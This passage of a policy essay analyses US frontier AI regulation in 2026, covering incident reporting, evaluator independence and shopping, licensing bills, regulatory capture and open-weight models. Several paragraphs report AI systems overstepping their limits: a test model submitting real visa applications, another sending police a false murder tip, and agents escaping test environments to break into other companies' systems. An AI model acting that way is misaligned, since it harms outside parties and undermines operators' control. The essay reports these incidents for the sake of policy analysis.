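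Under the order, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Tech Policy Press reports that, before the May draft, some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", which the final text rules out. Ropes & Gray (2026) reads the disclaimer as support for the administration's voluntary approach.

The September accord with six companies came with a second executive order, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads the work. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task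 force gets to work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer hard questions about how the government should handle AI.

On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for the accord, which Stan lists. By 31 December each company is to have an external auditor, an internal team that monitors model safety, and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

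The administration took a harder line on incidents. In early October Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

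The task force responded that all companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The administration clearly announced a mandate, but its legal force is uncertain. The statement mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the companies but named no penalty and cited no statute. Three weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, had found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour, and Congress has not passed one since. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

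The government has since begun to define what companies should report. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is designing the process. Voluntary guidance from three federal agencies defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that undermine the limits its operator has set. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, and it recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before restarting a system. Hoefer writes that the visa applications look like an incident under this definition, although nobody had hacked anything.

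Candid reports are a legal risk for the companies that write them, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to show what a company knew and when. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report, much as the FAA does for pilots. But Emergent is a software company's news page, so the story needs better confirmation.

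When Hashim and colleagues say that a licensing bill would formalise the administration's approach, they probably mean that companies already have strong reasons to get the government's consent before a major release. Their remark is wrong as a description of the law, since the June order disclaims licensing. But officials can see a model before its release, and the June directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that they can make a model unavailable afterwards. A company that remembers this may delay a release until it knows that officials don't object, even if no rule requires it to. A licensing law would turn this informal practice into a procedure with published criteria.

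### From evidence to a decision

Anthropic's June 2026 framework explains in more detail how a government could block a release based on test results. It covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

The developer first tests its models for these dangers. It publishes a safety plan, a report with each release of a significantly more capable or less protected model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. The risk report should let outsiders reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who knows everything the company knows. The developer also certifies each year that it has followed its plan, and can be fined for a material misrepresentation.

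An independent evaluator then examines the models and the unredacted reports. It can question the company, and it publishes a review stating whether it agrees with the company's risk assessment. It must keep trade secrets confidential, but the company generally can't stop it from publishing criticism, including criticism of the company's conduct during the review.

A government agency reads all of this. In the version Anthropic sets out, it looks for four violations:

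1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from models in use, even with their safeguards.

If the agency finds a violation, it can seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until the violation is fixed. In extreme cases it can restrict a model that people are already using. The framework also offers ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with a faster procedure or temporary orders for imminent catastrophes. It might also be allowed to act only on the four violations, and never on its own assessment of the risk.

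If a developer rates its model's cyber risk as low and the evaluator calls it significant, that is the fourth violation, and the agency can act. If the evaluator agrees with the developer but the agency's own experts are alarmed, the last limit bars the agency from acting on that alarm unless it can show that the evaluator lacked qualifications, independence, time or access. This protects companies from an overconfident or hostile regulator, but it makes the system rely heavily on the evaluator's judgment.

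The timing of the review is a larger weakness. The developer publishes its report on a new model when it releases the model, and the evaluator reviews the most recent risk report, which may be months old. The framework does not require a favourable review before release. A dangerous model could be in public use before any outsider had examined it, and if the company had published the weights, the agency could not get them back. Anthropic presents these powers as options and says governments could start with something lighter, so a legislature could add a review before release. But as written, the framework gives the government weaker control over the first dangerous model than Amodei's call for a power to block releases suggests.

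The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It covers theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that greatly raises the risk. The visa applications and the false police tip would probably not qualify. The 15-day deadline would also have done little about the delay in Philadelphia, because it runs from the day the company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. A company that monitors its models badly can report an incident months after it happens and still meet the deadline, so a law also needs to require companies to look for incidents.

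### The bills in Congress

All three federal bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. They differ mainly in who tests the model and whether the developer must wait for a decision before releasing it. The table adds Anthropic's framework for comparison.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | When | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The regulator may block a model | No general approval before release | Survive |
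| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator must approve a model | Before release | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary may block a model | Before internal or external use | Survive |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency or court, after a violation | Mostly after release | Survive unless Congress passes a strong federal law |

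Hashim and colleagues welcome all three bills but consider SAFE the strongest, because it combines government testing with binding safety standards and makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let officials limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". Supporters of any of the three bills could say that it serves this goal.

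SAFE's main defect is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, so testers would eventually test models several generations newer than those the drafters had in mind.

None of the bills will be easy to pass. Duball reported in September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. SAFE is the only bill with support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

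The survival of state laws is a recent change. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft released in the same week as the June order would have temporarily preempted some state AI laws. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Frontier laws have not produced fifty different rulebooks so far, though supporters of preemption reasonably worry that a company couldn't sensibly follow that many for one model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as using the same core template. Illinois even preempts its own cities and counties.

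A weak federal law that displaced the state laws could leave the public less protected than it is now. Anthropic therefore opposes preemption unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as the strongest in its framework. Even then, it wants federal law to preempt only state rules on the same functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and companies that followed the federal rules could still be sued under state law. Anthropic could gain from a single set of rules, so this position goes against one of its commercial interests. But Anthropic already does most of what the framework requires, so it has less to lose than its rivals from strict state laws.

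### Government staff, licensed evaluators or an industry body

Whoever tests a model needs to understand it, report honestly, finish in time and withstand pressure from politicians, and no arrangement does well on all four.

| | Government staff | Licensed private evaluators | Industry-run body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can use classified knowledge, but must compete with company salaries | Can specialise, but quality will vary | Closest to the technology |
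| Independence from developers | Strongest | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Weakest |
| Speed | Depends on staff numbers | Several can work in parallel | Can change its rules quickly |
| Exposure to political pressure | Highest | Moderate, through the licence | Lower, though officials may supervise it |

Government testing is feasible. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, and found things about both that the public would want to know. Governments also have secret knowledge of how real attackers work, so their officials can judge whether a model would help an attacker. The NSA can hardly share that knowledge with a start-up. But Congress would have to fund enough staff to avoid a backlog of models awaiting tests.

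FRONTIER and MONITOR both assign testing to private evaluators. A draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the evaluators that developers hire, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme, according to DLA Piper (2026). Like the FAA's reliance on Boeing's own engineers, licensing lets a small agency oversee a lot of testing, but it carries some of the same dangers.

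The third possibility is an industry-run body. A plan from the summer of 2026 was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them from the business. The brokers fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. This arrangement is attractive in a field where companies know far more than officials. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them, whereas a body for frontier AI might have only six. Any of the six could threaten to leave or withhold its fees, which would deprive the regulator of a good part of its budget. Each member would also know that a strict ruling against a rival could soon be used against itself.

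People also move between these institutions because few people have the necessary skills. Since working on the report by Singer and colleagues on California's law, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives California's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to judge its models leniently now. Banning such moves would make evaluators harder to recruit. Anthropic suggests a cooling-off period as a compromise.

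A mix of private and government testing seems better than relying on any one kind of tester. Private evaluators could do most of the testing, while government staff set the standards, handle the classified tests and repeat a sample of the others. The government would then notice if the private results were consistently too favourable, which it couldn't do without its own testers. Anthropic also wants the government to build up its ability to test models, and says government testing could eventually replace private evaluation.

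### Evaluator shopping

A developer that can choose its evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Banks did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis, when they chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds.

The effect can be large even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that a model is too dangerous to release, and that each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of missing this, independently of the others. (These figures are invented.) If the developer has to accept whichever evaluator it is given, the dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing. If it can sound out all five and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one will pass the model is

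1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67.

The developer has more than tripled its chance of a favourable report without bribing anyone. Repeat business makes the problem worse, because evaluators will learn that being strict wins them fewer contracts.

Anthropic proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they reason in public. The agencies would then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding and shareholdings. Their pay could come from a common fund instead of the company they are judging.

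An experiment in pollution auditing suggests that such reforms can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. A smokestack reading is also much easier to check than a judgement about a model's dangers.

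Random assignment also needs many capable evaluators, and Anthropic admits that a mature supply does not yet exist. If there are only two or three, a developer can learn their habits and prepare for any of them. Some may also have worked for the developer before. Public money for new evaluators would help, but it will take longer than the accord allows. The six companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and nothing in the published deadlines prevents them from shopping around. Under Illinois law, the developer also hires its own auditor, who must be independent and experienced.

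### When officials misuse the power to block

A regulator with the power to stop dangerous models could also stop a harmless one for a bad reason. A president might want to punish a company whose chief executive had criticised the government, or delay a model until its developer agreed to sell it to the armed forces. Officials could do as much harm by approving a friendly company's dangerous model. In either case, they could justify the decision with safety tests that few outsiders can check.

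This is a reason to worry about the present arrangement as much as about the bills. The task force's leaders all hold other posts in the administration, including at the Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission. The threshold for covered models is classified, and the government never explained why it lifted its restrictions on Fable 5. There is no proof that politics drove that episode, but if it did, a company in Anthropic's position would have found that hard to show.

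Licensing is more open to this kind of abuse than a power to block is. Officials who block a model have to issue an order, which they can be made to justify in court, but they can hold up a licence by doing nothing. A firm deadline in the licensing law could reduce the danger, but the law would also have to set out what happens if the regulator misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. If it is not, officials can still abuse their power by delaying.

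Anthropic's framework has three main answers: court enforcement, a closed list of violations, and equal treatment of models with equivalent capabilities. Equal treatment may be the most useful, because a judge can compare the agency's decisions. If the agency blocked one company's model and allowed another with the same test results, it would have to explain the difference. A judge can't make that comparison for the most advanced model on the market, which has no equivalent and is the one officials are most likely to argue about.

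Courts are slow, and a model can do a lot of damage during a lawsuit. The framework's temporary orders are a sensible solution. The agency could act at once in an emergency, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A company wrongly blocked for three weeks would suffer a real but usually bearable loss. Legislators could also reduce the risk by giving the power to an agency whose head the president can't easily dismiss. All three bills instead give it to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will.

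### Models that stay inside the company

A check at public release comes too late to prevent harm from a company's own use of a model before then. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, lets its engineers use it from April and releases it in October. For six months, thousands of copies might write the company's software and run its experiments, with access to its internal systems. A regulator that looks only at releases would not see the model until October, or at all if the company never released it.

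This matters most for cyberattacks and loss of control, because a model can cause these harms before it has any customers. The visa applications came from a model that Anthropic was testing, and GovAI describes agents that escaped testing environments and broke into other companies' systems. Biological misuse by the public mostly depends on release, although a thief could steal the model first.

Most of the American rules only partly cover internal use. The June executive order gives the government access before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, which may be long after the developer's own staff have started to use it. California goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic would include internal models in its risk reports if they are substantially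 riskier than the ones it sells. Under both approaches, the government would learn about the danger, but the company would not need permission before its staff start using the model.

Internal models can also make later ones more dangerous. If a model designs its own successor, it may pass on a flaw that nobody has noticed, and the company's researchers may understand the successor less well than one they had built themselves. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures would at least show regulators where to look for such problems.

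Of the three bills, SAFE goes furthest, because its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. Such a rule has to define deployment carefully, because engineers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so the law can't forbid all use before the tests are finished. It could allow work in a sealed environment and require a check before the model gets access to the internet, the company's code or its research systems. That would work only if the environment really were sealed. Anthropic's model was supposed to be using a practice form when it reached the State Department's website, so regulators would need to inspect the test environment before they inspected the model.

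## Whether regulation entrenches the largest companies

Some of the largest AI companies are asking for frontier AI rules, and critics suspect that they want protection from competitors. Rules could protect them in three ways. Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take up a bigger share of a small company's budget. If a company needs approval before it can sell anything, a newcomer may run out of money while it waits. And large companies have the staff and political access to influence the rules. Each problem needs its own remedy, because a law that exempts small companies from the costs, for example, could still let large ones design the tests.

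### Stigler's theory

The suspicion has a long history in economics. Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but that people now identify it with the idea that regulation serves private interests.

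Stigler listed four things an industry may want from a government: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Cash is the least attractive if new companies can join the industry and claim a share. American oil companies therefore preferred import quotas. By Stigler's figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. In long-distance trucking, more than 5,000 applicants a year sought new licences, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling even as they carried far more freight.

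Trucks were a substitute for railways. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler also compared weight limits across the states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads were good. The link with good roads also fits a public-spirited explanation, since heavy trucks damage bad roads.

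If Stigler was right, the leading AI companies are likely to favour licences that newcomers struggle to get and rules that hold back substitutes, such as models with published weights. They are also likely to resist rules that mainly cut their own profits.

Stigler pointed out some of the theory's limits. Politics tends to give small firms more influence than their market share would. The oil quotas, for instance, gave the smallest refiners the most relative to their size. But Stigler described this as typical of industries with many firms, and frontier AI has few. An essay in ProMarket, an economics publication based at the University of Chicago, argues that Stigler's most famous line claims too much. Another ProMarket essay (2021) says the theory has trouble explaining why regulation begins, because industries so often oppose new rules. The theory is better at explaining what happens once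 an agency exists, so the sincerity of the companies now asking for an AI regulator is a poor guide to how that regulator will behave in ten years.

### A $10 million compliance bill

If complying with a frontier AI law cost every developer $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 2% of revenue from a firm earning $500 million and 50% from one earning $20 million. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, so the same cost would be about 0.015% of its revenue. In practice, a company with many models would pay more than a company with one, but Anthropic is very unlikely to pay the roughly 3,000 times more that would match the smallest firm's burden as a share of revenue.

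A threshold of $500 million in revenue, like California's, spares small firms the burden, but a firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million owes $10 million. If its profit is 10% of revenue before that expense, crossing the line cuts its profit from about $50 million to about $40 million. It would have to reach $600 million in revenue to earn as much as it did just below the line. Until then, it has a reason to stop growing or to sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department.

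Legislators could avoid a sudden jump in cost at the revenue threshold by phasing in the duties. If the cost rose steadily from zero at $500 million in revenue to $10 million at $1 billion, a firm would lose only two cents of each extra dollar of revenue and would still gain by growing. Safety work is harder to phase in this way because a biology test has to be run in full, so a grace period may be more practical. A firm that crossed the threshold could start by publishing a safety plan and have a year or two before it needed outside tests. The threshold should also rise with inflation, or it will gradually cover smaller firms.

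Good public estimates of what the existing laws cost are hard to find. A company that already tests its models could probably do most of what the state laws require with a small team. Five employees at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of revenue for a firm earning $500 million (these figures are again invented). Licensing would cost much more if it required long laboratory trials. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, so a $10 million licensing bill would add about a seventh to the cost of such a run.

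Costs also rise when each state has its own rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that a patchwork is costly and confusing and argues for a single federal law that preempts state laws. The three state laws now share a template. If they diverge, small companies that operate nationally will suffer most, and preemption will seem to help newcomers more than the largest companies.

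Delay may cost a newcomer more than the compliance work does. A company that spends $150 million a year and has no product yet, for example, would spend $75 million during a six-month wait for approval, before it could earn anything. A large company would have to wait too, but it could keep selling its previous model. A fixed deadline for the regulator would help with this, but exempting small companies from fees would not.

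### What happened after the GDPR

The best-measured example from the technology industry is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them look like a user in France, and used software to record each site's vendors.

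One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so the market for these services became 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook, which own many of the biggest vendors, gained most in relative terms. The effect was largest in advertising, where vendor use fell 24% and concentration rose 25%.

By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. But in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, concentration was still 6% higher than before.

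Both supporters and critics of AI rules can cite this study. Most of the change came within two days of the deadline, which is good evidence that the law caused the initial rise in concentration. The recovery is harder to interpret. Vendor use had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old habits when they saw no penalties. Stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last. The study measured how many sites used each vendor, not prices or quality, so it can't show whether anyone was worse off.

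Unlike California's AI law, which has a revenue threshold, the GDPR has no general exemption for small companies, so its example may exaggerate what the AI law would do. But an exemption might not have prevented this effect. Website owners chose their own vendors, and they probably favoured the large ones partly because they seemed legally safer. A hospital buying an AI system might likewise prefer a developer with a government certificate, and a small developer could lose the sale for lacking a certificate that the law never required it to have. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting exempt developers take the same tests voluntarily at public expense.

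### Two kinds of aviation regulation

For decades, American airlines had almost exactly the protection that Stigler described. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which made some of aviation's early safety rules, also decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. A new airline had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. Stigler noted in 1971 that the board had not allowed a new trunk line (a major long-distance airline) since 1938. Southwest Airlines started in 1971 by flying only within Texas, which kept it outside the board's authority. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, uses the board's record as a warning about AI.

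Congress ended this system with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 and closed the board a few years later. Safety regulation, which had moved to the FAA in 1958, stayed in place. Many new airlines started, all of which had to meet the FAA's safety requirements, and the fatal accident rate kept falling. Mergers later left a few big airlines with most of the American market, so removing entry controls did not guarantee lasting competition. But the episode shows that a government can regulate safety strictly without deciding how many companies an industry needs.

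An AI licence should therefore depend only on whether the model is safe enough. Requiring the regulator to also consider whether the market needs another model, or whether a new one would harm "orderly" competition, would encourage the regulator to behave as the CAB did.

The small number of companies that make large jets is less reassuring. Convair stopped making airliners in the 1960s after heavy losses, Lockheed stopped in the 1980s, and Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Since then, Boeing and Airbus have dominated the world market. A competing jet from China's COMAC entered service in 2023, but its Chinese certificate does not by itself let Western airlines fly it.

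The evidence is mixed on whether certification explains why so few companies make airliners. Designing an airliner and building the factory costs billions of dollars, and the cost per aircraft falls steeply with the number sold, so the industry would probably have few makers even without a regulator. Airbus entered in the 1970s and met the safety requirements, with a great deal of help from European governments. Canada's Bombardier also got its C Series jet certified, but the programme had drained the company's finances, and Bombardier handed control of it to Airbus in 2018. Manufacturers don't usually publish certification costs separately from other development costs, so outsiders can't tell how much difference they made.

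Certification favours established makers when it lets them amend an existing certificate. Boeing could develop the 737 MAX as an amendment to a certificate from 1967, while a newcomer with a comparable aircraft would need a new certificate. AI rules could easily create the same advantage if they allow quick approval for new versions of approved models. Regulators could reduce this advantage by basing the amount of testing on how much a model's abilities and safeguards have changed, and by giving new companies credit for tests they have already done well.

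### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. He wrote on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

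Kahn reports that Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026 and compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues. Sacks predicted that American models would have to wait for approval while China's would not. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant needs far less money to open than an AI laboratory, and new dishes do not require months of testing.

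Criticism has come from the left and from rival companies too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, accused the big laboratories of asking to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he calls them "a cartel by any other name". He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them.

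Gomez was referring to the laboratories' wish for relief from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on prices or output. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety tests, shared information and pooled resources could reduce severe risks, and that fear of antitrust cases may discourage companies from trying them. These activities are easier to defend than an agreement to delay new models. Six companies that agree to release nothing for six months may prevent a disaster, but they also restrict output, as cartels do. A government could publicly order such a pause itself for a fixed period, so that the companies would not need a general exemption.

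Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. When two Axios journalists wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were "begging" for limits, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors. The timing of the warnings is weak evidence of motive, because Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, well before Chinese models were a serious commercial threat. Commercial pressure may still influence which remedies Anthropic prefers.

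The critics also have interests, since Sacks is an investor and Gomez's company, Cohere, competes with the companies he criticises. Those interests don't make their criticisms wrong, just as Anthropic's interest doesn't make its warnings wrong. The airlines had selfish reasons to ask for safety rules in 1926, and the rules were still useful. A rule should be judged by whom it restricts and whether its safety benefit justifies the restriction.

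### How good the companies' replies are

Amodei's main reply is that the rules Anthropic supports bind Anthropic itself. Kahn quotes an August 2026 post in which Amodei said the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, with exemptions based on revenue or training costs. The state laws and Anthropic's own framework fit this description, since both have size thresholds. A law that exempts every firm earning less than $500 million is unlikely to do much direct harm to a startup.

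The reply is weaker for medium-sized companies. A rule can bind every large developer equally and still favour Anthropic, which already does most of what it proposes, while a rival that has just crossed the threshold must build the whole system. But the leading companies prefer different rules, which counts against the idea of a single cartel. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill with independent tests every six months and penalties that the state's attorney general could seek in court, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five big developers and likewise describes a variety of proposals without clear rules.

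Another reply is that training costs already keep most newcomers out, so regulation makes little difference. Amodei says that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power. Another $10 million will rarely be decisive for a company that has to spend billions on chips. But this barrier may be falling. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). If good models keep getting cheaper to build, the cost of regulation will matter more, so legislators shouldn't use today's training costs to justify an expensive law.

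### Developers who publish their weights

Open-weight developers face a different problem, which a size threshold only partly solves. The chipmaker Nvidia organised the July letter defending open-weight models, which had 77 signatories by PPC Land's count. Nvidia too has something to gain, since it sells chips to people who run open models. The letter asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared data and tools, and avoid premature restrictions. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed they were missing, which left Anthropic as the main holdout.

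Amodei answered in a post for Anthropic that the company had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He said that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and an exemption for less capable ones. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Both may be good for national security, but they would handicap some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

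Masnick scorns the distinction, and his title says Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The same test can indeed affect open and closed models very differently. In the earlier biological-weapons example, a model without safeguards could at most double an attacker's chance of success, while one with safeguards that stop 90% of attackers could multiply it by eleven. An open model gets little credit for safeguards that users can remove, so it is still limited to doubling the chance. A closed developer could therefore sell a far more capable model than an open developer could publish.

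This difference reflects a real difference in risk, so it doesn't prove regulatory capture, but legislators shouldn't ignore it. If an equally capable foreign model is already available for download, stopping a domestic company from releasing its own protects companies with closed models and does little for safety. A regulator should compare the new model with what attackers can already get. It should also test the closed model's safeguards rather than take the company's word for how well they work, because an exaggerated claim would give closed models an undeserved advantage.

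An open-weight developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it can't report every incident or retest every altered version. A law that required this would amount to a ban on open-weight releases. A fairer law would place most of the developer's duties before release, including tests of what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. After release, the developer would have to report incidents it learns about. Organizations that run copies, such as hospitals or banks, can report their own incidents.

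Overly strict versions of these rules would also hurt researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Researchers can study and modify open models far more freely than closed ones, so a rule that removed open models could leave outsiders less able to check the remaining companies' safety claims.

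### Who controls the tests

A company that controls the standards can gain from regulation even without a licence. Gomez gives the example of American credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three of them as approved evaluators and never published criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The market for licensed AI evaluators could be closed to newcomers in the same way, unless the regulator publishes its criteria and has to approve anyone who meets them.

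Large companies can influence standards even without a law. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that the September accord at the White House left audits to the companies' own boards and provided for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation. But anyone worried about regulatory capture has reason to worry about the accord too, because the signatories set many of their own standards and firms outside the negotiations had no vote.

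The table gives a rough judgement of how much each design would help incumbents.

| Design | Compliance costs for small firms | Barrier to new models | Incumbents' influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure above a size threshold | Low | Low | Low to medium |
| Outside tests above a size threshold, with publicly funded evaluators | Low | Low to medium | Medium |
| Voluntary accord among large companies | Low | Low at first | High |
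| Licensing above a compute threshold, whatever the company's size | High | High | Medium to high |
| Industry-run body that decides who may release a model | Depends on its rules | High | Very high |

Disclosure is the safest choice for competition, though companies can still lobby over what it covers. Licensing is much riskier, though a licence with published criteria, a firm deadline and an appeal to the courts would be much harder for incumbents to exploit than one that an official could withhold without giving a reason. An industry-run body with power over releases is the worst of these designs, especially if it has an antitrust exemption, because each member would help decide whether its competitors could sell their products.

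Exempting small companies does the most for competition, but it lets those with dangerous models escape the rules. The government could instead apply the rules to these companies and pay for their tests, so that they wouldn't face the same costs as large developers. At $10 million each, testing 20 of them would cost $200 million a year, which is little compared with what the industry spends on training.

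## Whether regulation slows beneficial progress

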